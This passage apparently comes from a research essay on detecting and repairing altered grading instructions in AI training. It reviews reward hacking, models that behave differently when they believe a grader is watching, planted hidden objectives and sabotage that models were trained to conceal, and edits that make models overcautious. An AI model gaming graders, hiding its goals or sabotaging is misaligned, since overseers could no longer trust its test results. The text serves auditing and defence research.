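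Some of Anthropic's experience fits the reward-seeking explanation. Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in environments whose prompts mentioned one, but it also wrote them in tasks without a reviewer, so the expectation of a grader may have generalised. Anthropic also trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to hack rewards. According to thezvi, this model often did whatever would raise its score when a reward or grader was in view, but otherwise looked fairly well aligned. It hacked significantly less when researchers described an impossible coding task as a test for reward hacking, whereas before the hacking training that description had barely affected its behaviour.

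A change of this kind would fail the second test for a value shift, because the behaviour depends on a cue. But the cue could be common. If a model treated most conversations as probably graded, it would show the behaviour in most of them, and users would not care much why.

Højmark and colleagues developed a way to separate the two explanations. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on synthetic documents, written to look like academic papers, news articles and textbooks. One set of documents implied that graders reward a particular way of writing loops in Python, called list comprehensions, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary for-loops. The other set implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated:

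grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers for-loops

If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model with only a general preference for comprehensions would write them equally often in both cases, so its gap would be near zero. The opposing authority is included because, without it, a model told that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too and write them to be helpful.

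The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gap stayed small when the documents set two authorities other than graders against each other. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

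Honesty tests showed the same pattern. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed that tool to finish the task. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The researchers had instilled the belief that graders rewarded either honesty or finishing the task. The early checkpoint behaved similarly with either belief, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on which one it held.

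Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose dispositions they knew. Redwood Research had trained one copy of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack. Its average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly. When the researchers trained three models to defer to the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively, the gaps on short Python tasks were in favour of the intended authority each time.

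The method measures sensitivity to a grader, and a small gap does not prove that a model has adopted a value. The goblins could be a habit that depends on neither values nor graders. The two explanations can also both be partly true. To measure how much each contributes after a grading edit, researchers could train one model under the approved instructions and another under the altered text, then instil opposite beliefs about the grader in copies of each. Suppose the first model gives cautious answers 30% or 50% of the time, depending on the belief, and the second 50% or 70%. The belief accounts for 20 percentage points in each model, and the altered instructions account for another 20 under either belief. Only the difference due to the instructions would be evidence that the model had adopted the criterion itself.

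A reward-seeking model might drop the altered behaviour once it learned that graders rewarded something else, which would help a defender. But it may also behave well in any test that looks like grading. This is a serious drawback, because good test results would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Training against the bad behaviour might teach the model only that this particular grader penalises it.

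### Whether later training removes the effect

The effects of a grading error sometimes fade after the error is fixed. While training the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used a dataset meant to teach it to report its own misbehaviour. A bug caused the training to reinforce the misbehaviour as well. The partly trained model became about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable stage to continue bad behaviour that someone else had started in its answer. It also did worse on tests of harmlessness and sycophancy. According to the passage thezvi quotes, fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour. Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the error.

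Other kinds of further training have mixed effects. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied training that makes a model's answers more consistent. In one experiment, two methods reduced misaligned behaviour, by 22% and 17%, while a third increased it under some settings. Liu and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the method. In their experiments, imitation training erased political preferences that preference training left nearly unchanged.

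Training that targets an unwanted behaviour can reduce it more than ordinary training does. Anthropic reports evidence that environments designed to teach good behaviour substantially reduce reward hacking and reward-seeking. According to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are also far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But developers had been looking for reward hacking for years. They could not target a moderate preference that nobody had identified, and ordinary training would remove it only by chance.

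An effect can also outlast the original reward if the model's answers are reused as training data. The goblins appeared in GPT-5.5, whose training examples still contained them. Anthropic describes a similar route for written reasoning. Early in its training, Mythos Preview imitated transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A company that discovers an altered grading instruction therefore has to find the affected model's answers and remove them from the training data for later models, as well as restoring the approved text and going back to a clean checkpoint.

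## Detecting altered criteria from the trained model's behaviour

A company can correct the effects of an altered grading instruction only if someone discovers the change. If nobody caught the edit through review, logs or tests of the judge model, only the finished model is left to check. According to the fifth premise, nobody will find the shift in its behaviour.

Auditors have to notice that the model has changed in a way nobody intended, infer which criterion the training rewarded, and trace that criterion to a particular edit. Each step is usually harder than the one before, and an investigation can stall between any two of them. OpenAI, for example, noticed that its models were mentioning goblins months before it found the reward that caused it.

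Every training run changes a model, so a difference between two checkpoints is not suspicious in itself. Auditors need to know what the approved instructions should have produced, which they can estimate using the mathematics of reward training.

### What two checkpoints reveal about the reward

Reward training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single prompt, training then tries to maximise the average, over the new model's answers, of:

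reward − β · log(new probability / old probability)

The average of the log term is the KL divergence between the new model and the old one. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

To find the best possible model, define a target that gives each answer this probability:

target probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

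Z is the sum of old probability × exp(reward / β) over every possible answer, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

reward = β · log(target probability / old probability) + β · log Z

Putting this expression in place of the reward in the first formula makes the old probabilities cancel. What remains is:

β · log Z − β · (KL divergence between the new model and the target)

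Training cannot change Z, so it does best when the divergence is zero, which means that the new model equals the target. At that point:

reward = β · log(new probability / old probability) + β · log Z

*Direct Preference Optimization* bases its training method on this result, and auditors can use the same result to infer the reward from a trained model. If they have the weights of both checkpoints, they can calculate the log-ratio for any answer and estimate how much training favoured it.

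Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because the sum covers every possible answer. But Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when auditors compare two answers to the same prompt, though not when they compare answers to different prompts. The same paper proves that two rewards lead to the same best model if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Auditors therefore could not detect an edit that gave every answer to a prompt the same bonus, because it would have no effect on the model.

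Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job for a start-up, and the model has only two possible answers. Answer A makes a direct recommendation, and answer B mostly warns about the risks. With β = 0.1, the calculation is:

| | Answer A (direct) | Answer B (cautious) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability after training | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| log(new / old) | −0.693 | 0.560 |
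| β × log(new / old) | −0.069 | 0.056 |
| Score under the approved rubric | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The model changed as if B had scored about 0.125 higher than A, but the approved rubric scores A 0.10 higher than B. Under the approved rubric, the formula predicts that the probability of A would rise to about 0.80, but it fell to 0.30. One such mismatch could be an accident, so auditors would repeat the calculation on hundreds of prompts and read the pairs of answers where the score gap implied by training differs most from the gap under the approved rubric.

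### Where the formula breaks down

The formula is exact only if training reaches its optimum, and real runs stop earlier. Some also use a different penalty, or none. An auditor who doesn't know β can still tell which answer training favoured, but not by how much. GRPO adds further distortion by dividing by the spread of rewards, which rescales the reward differences separately for each prompt.

The difference between two checkpoints reflects all the training between them. If a run rewarded correctness, safety and style together, the estimate combines the effects of all three. Saving a checkpoint before and after each training stage helps separate these effects.

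Even then, the estimate is most reliable for answers that the model might have written during training. For very unusual answers, the log-ratio mostly reflects how changes learned from other answers carried over. Estimates for long answers are also noisy, because the log-ratio of a 300-word answer adds up hundreds of small changes in the probability of individual words. A new punctuation habit could outweigh a change in the advice.

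A control run avoids some of these problems. The company trains a second copy from the same starting checkpoint, with the same prompts and settings but the approved instructions. Subtracting one model's equation from the other's removes the starting model and any rewards the two runs share:

altered reward − approved reward = β · log(probability in suspect model / probability in control) + a term for the prompt

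In the example, the control would give A about 80% and B about 20%. The suspect model gives them 30% and 70%, so the edit moved the gap between the answers by about 0.22 in B's favour. Apart from rounding, this matches the sum of 0.125 and 0.10.

A full control run costs as much as the original, so a company could instead run one on a sample of prompts or on a smaller model, though the edit might affect the smaller model differently. It would also want two controls, because models trained in the same way still differ by chance, and comparing the controls would show how much.

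### From favoured answers to a written criterion

Investigators who have a list of answers that training favoured must still infer the criterion behind them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to turn preference labels back into written principles. A language model reads labelled comparisons one at a time and proposes principles that could explain each label. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, and the principles that best predict the labels become the recovered constitution.

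The researchers tested the method on reversed human preferences, where the "correct" answer was the one most people had rejected. Without a constitution, GPT-4o's choices matched 27% of the reversed labels. With a constitution recovered from 65 comparisons, they matched 66% of the labels on 65 new ones. In a larger test, with 324 comparisons in each set, the figures were 34% and 61%. The method can recover criteria that conflict with the language model's default judgments, which is useful to an auditor looking for criteria the company would not approve. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so the result also depends on using a model that can apply them.

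An auditor could produce the labels from two checkpoints by marking as preferred whichever answer training favoured. Findeis and colleagues did not try this. Their software's default settings would also miss a narrow edit, because they discard any principle relevant to less than 10% of the comparisons. They would miss a criterion confined to a domain with 3% of the prompts, for example, unless the auditor ran the method on that domain alone.

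Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, use regression instead. They first convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such numbers down into recognisable features, then learns 32 ways in which the two answers in a pair tend to differ. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, for each feature, the researchers fit:

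probability that answer 1 wins = σ(a + b · feature difference + c · length difference)

The coefficient b measures how strongly the labels favour the feature after controlling for length. On average across seven datasets, the features achieved 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing, with only about four features active in each pair. On LMArena, a site where the public votes between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's older preference data, by contrast, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points.

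This method is well suited to comparing labels from before and after a change to the rubric. If warnings raised an answer's win rate by 2 points in last month's labels and by 15 in this month's, the auditor has a named criterion to investigate. The altered criterion could still lie in the third of the signal that the method does not explain. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, because their representation of meaning probably does not capture correctness. The method would therefore be poor at finding an edit that made a judge tolerate errors.

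### Inferring a reward from answers alone

Inverse reinforcement learning infers, without labels, a reward that would explain a model's behaviour. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then fitted a reward that scored the trained model's answers above the original model's. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or harmless with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. When the original training had gone badly, the smaller model's recovered reward was right half the time, no better than guessing.

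In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), who include some of the same researchers, replaced the single estimate with a range of plausible rewards. They divided pairs of answers from before and after training into five rounds and updated the range after each, and it narrowed every time. To check the result, they trained the original model on the recovered reward. After one round of evidence, the reward was so poorly determined that the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing broken, evasive text. With rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as it did under the true reward.

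Helpfulness was harder to recover than toxicity. Using a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 1 billion clearly improved the results on toxicity, but raised accuracy on helpfulness only from 72.5% to 72.9%. Most criteria that an insider might alter are more like helpfulness, because no list of words identifies them.

Both studies also gave the auditor a large advantage, because the researchers knew which quality the training had rewarded and chose prompts to bring it out. Both assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. If those features cannot express the true criterion, the range of plausible rewards may narrow around a wrong one. Both methods produce a scoring function, so someone still has to read high-scoring and low-scoring answers and put the criterion into words.

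Another approach compares the two checkpoints' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations from before and after additional training. The agent inferred the subject of that training significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. This is useful to an auditor who has no idea what to ask about. But narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour that emerges more diffusely may be harder to find. An edit that changes 0.6% of the labels in a broad training run is probably one of these harder cases.

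### Why several criteria can fit the same behaviour

Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the smaller model's recovered reward as they fitted it. Eight separated toxic from harmless text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. The model's behaviour alone was not enough to determine which was right. Recovering written principles has the same problem. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain a dataset equally well, and that the annotators may not have had any of them in mind. Some constitutions recovered from ordinary human preferences included a principle favouring wordy or redundant answers, which the annotators probably never followed consciously.

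More data of the same kind may not help. Movva and colleagues point out that labels can reveal a preference for a quality only if the compared answers differ in that quality. If both answers always have a neutral tone, no number of comparisons will show whether the judge rewards neutrality. It is equally hard to tell which of two qualities the judge rewards if they always occur together.

Auditors can get around this by writing the answers themselves. Suppose the answers that training favoured are both more cautious and longer. The auditors write four answers to the same question, covering every combination, and calculate β × log(new / old) for each. The results might be:

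| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Cautious | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The cautious answers average 0.10 more than the direct ones, and the long answers average 0.02 more than the short ones, so training mostly rewarded caution. Because the model might never have written some of these answers, the auditors should repeat the test on many questions before trusting the result.

The choice of question matters as much as the choice of answers, because a prompt is informative only when the candidate criteria rank its answers differently. For example, a judge might have rewarded caution in general, or only advice to consult a professional. The auditors could separate these possibilities by asking what to do when fog comes down on a hill walk, but not by asking about money or health, where the careful answer usually recommends a professional. To check whether the criterion was really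 to protect the company, they could ask about a fault in one of its products, where the careful answer for the user is awkward for the company.

In a simple test of this sort, Joselowitz and colleagues added toxic words to harmless sentences and removed them from toxic ones. The recovered rewards moved in the expected direction when the original training had gone well, but hardly moved when it had gone badly.

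Some ambiguity about which criteria were used in training will remain, but not all of it matters. Two criteria that rank every answer to every prompt in the same way, and by the same margins, produce the same model. Ambiguity is dangerous when two criteria agree on everything the auditors test but disagree on something users will ask.

### What blind audits have found

In a blind audit, one group of researchers plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. For one such audit in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found it. Success can depend heavily on the auditors' access. According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, while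 tools that read the model's internal features could recover the objective.

A human team can attempt such an exercise only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes AI agents that can repeat it from scratch. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data solved the exercise 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. In one successful run, the agent guessed from the model's internal features that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed the guess. Anthropic had developed the agent on the same exercise, so success rates on a new one may be somewhat lower.

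The auditors' success depended partly on searching the training data. That search would help less in detecting an edit to the grading instructions unless the auditors could also search the judge's scores and explanations.

AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or scepticism about AI regulation. They also trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

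With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activations did worse, and one meant to make the model more honest cut the rate to 22.3%, partly because models then reported faults they did not have.

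How the researchers had planted the behaviour affected success at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. For that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

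A grading edit resembles training on examples, since the model learns the criterion from which answers score well, not from a description of it. This suggests that auditors would find the edit relatively hard to detect. Detection may be easier in one respect, because nobody would normally train the model to deny the change. However, half of the conversations used to train the example-based models showed the planted behaviour, far more than most edits would affect, so a real shift could be much weaker.

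The agent found conspicuous behaviours easily. With chat alone, it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. In one group of models it detected scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, because the behaviour appeared only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. Three of the other tools each raised that to 14 or 15. Scepticism about regulation is closer to the kind of value shift that an insider might cause, and the result suggests that better prompts can help auditors find a shift on a subject they would not otherwise raise.

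The agent often failed to use the evidence it had. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have a model continue plain text but had to write the openings itself, it never tried this. In another case, it read summaries that described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and mistook this for flattery. Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when the researchers used it, so stronger investigators would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the benchmark does not measure false alarms, because every model in it had something to find.

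AuditBench's agent could question only the suspect model, whereas a company's auditors would also have the checkpoint from before the edit, the approved rubric, and perhaps a control. A blind audit of an altered rubric using those materials would be the most direct test of the fifth premise, but nobody appears to have run one.

### Single incidents and small averages

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher then had two hours to review the results, and sorted all five models correctly.

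The agent's report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations from the other two, but these did not raise the average scores, because even the benign models misbehaved fairly often. The researcher succeeded by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

A mild value shift, by contrast, would show up only in an average, because no single conversation in which a model gives careful advice is incriminating. Suppose an edit raises the share of answers with an unrequested warning from 20% to 24%. Auditors would need about 1,700 answers from each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, by the formula used earlier to test judge models on separate samples. Generating that many is easy, but the auditors have to think of counting warnings. An audit therefore needs both a person to read the worst conversations and a broad set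 of measurements to compare between checkpoints.

Secret loyalties that appear only in narrow circumstances are even harder to detect. Lamerton and Roger planted such loyalties in models, and black-box audits, which rely only on a model's outputs, mostly missed them. Checks of the training data did better.

The fifth premise therefore seems fairly likely to hold for a mild edit if auditors have only the finished model and don't know what to look for. It is much less likely to hold if they have both checkpoints and the approved rubric, though so far the argument for that rests more on mathematics than on experiments.

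### Tracing the criterion to an edit

Once auditors have a candidate criterion, they can search for when it began to affect the model. If there are 64 saved checkpoints, they test the middle one for the behaviour, discard the half where the change cannot have begun, and repeat. Six tests narrow the start to the interval between two neighbouring checkpoints. A gradual shift becomes measurable only some time after the edit, so the search through the company's logs should start before that interval.

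The auditors can then take the pairs of answers on which training most clearly departed from the approved rubric and have the judge model score them again under each version of the instructions in use at the time. A version that reverses the approved rubric's ranking of those pairs is a likely cause. If no version does, the cause may be something else, such as a change of judge model, a bug in the software that fills in the template, or an unrelated reward.

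An edit that coincides with a shift in the model's behaviour may not have caused it. To test whether it did, the company can train two small copies from the last checkpoint before the edit, one with each version of the instructions, and see whether only the copy trained with the edited version develops the behaviour. This would also protect an employee whose harmless edit happened to coincide with the shift. Even if the test confirmed that the edit caused the shift, it would not show whether the employee intended it.

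### Which models are suspect

The last clean checkpoint is the last one saved before training first used a score given under the altered text. Every later checkpoint in that run is suspect, including any in which the behaviour is too faint to measure. The company should stop the run and preserve the checkpoints, training data and scores, because investigators will need them to find out how far the effect spread.

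A suspect model can also affect models that do not share its weights.

| How the other model used the suspect model | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Started its own training from it | Treat the other model as suspect, and return to an ancestor from before the edit |
| Imitated its answers | Remove those answers, and repeat the training that used them |
| Learned from its verdicts as a judge | Have a clean judge score a sample again, and look for a consistent difference |
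| Learned from rubrics or prompts it wrote | Review them as new text, or have a clean model write replacements |

OpenAI could filter the goblins out of its training data with a list of creature words. For a preference such as caution, removing only the answers that look too cautious may not be enough. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* cites research in which traits passed from one model to another through data that looked innocuous. Treutlein and colleagues found a possible example. They removed all the private reasoning about sabotage from one saboteur's training conversations, yet when they gave the model the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic. The model may have learned this from the acts of sabotage still in the conversations, but the result is a reason to discard all of a suspect model's answers where the company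 can.

### When to retrain

The safest remedy is to retrain from the last clean checkpoint. If an edit took effect on day 22 of a 40-day run and nobody noticed until the end, the company loses 18 days of training. It cannot repeat only the prompts that the edit affected, because all later training built on weights that the edit had changed.

Corrective training from the current checkpoint is cheaper, but it may remove only the symptoms that auditors know about. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* cites earlier research in which backdoors survived safety training, and in which training against the bad behaviour could hide it rather than remove it. In AuditBench, models trained not to confess did so far less often but kept their hidden behaviours. If a company penalises every overcautious answer its auditors find, the model could still be overcautious in cases they did not check.

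Correcting the labels and retraining on them has worked better. Movva and colleagues identified comparisons in the LMArena data where voters had preferred harmful answers to refusals. Relabelling them improved results on a safety benchmark by 37% without reducing overall performance. This worked because the researchers knew which preference was at fault and could find the affected comparisons. That is another reason to identify the criterion before trying to repair the model.

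Corrective training seems reasonable when the edit was accidental, its effect is narrow, and the repaired model differs from a control no more than two controls differ from each other. Auditors should compare them on prompts that were not used in the repair and that rubric editors have never seen. A company should return to the clean checkpoint if the edit looks deliberate, if it cannot tell how far the effect spread, or if the model will grade or write training data for its successors. In the last case, even a small remaining shift could reach many later models.

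If the suspect model is already in use, the company can go back to an earlier version while it retrains. It cannot recall published weights, because other people will have copied them and may have trained their own models from them. Those developers need to know which versions the edit affected and what behaviour it rewarded, so they can test their own models for it.
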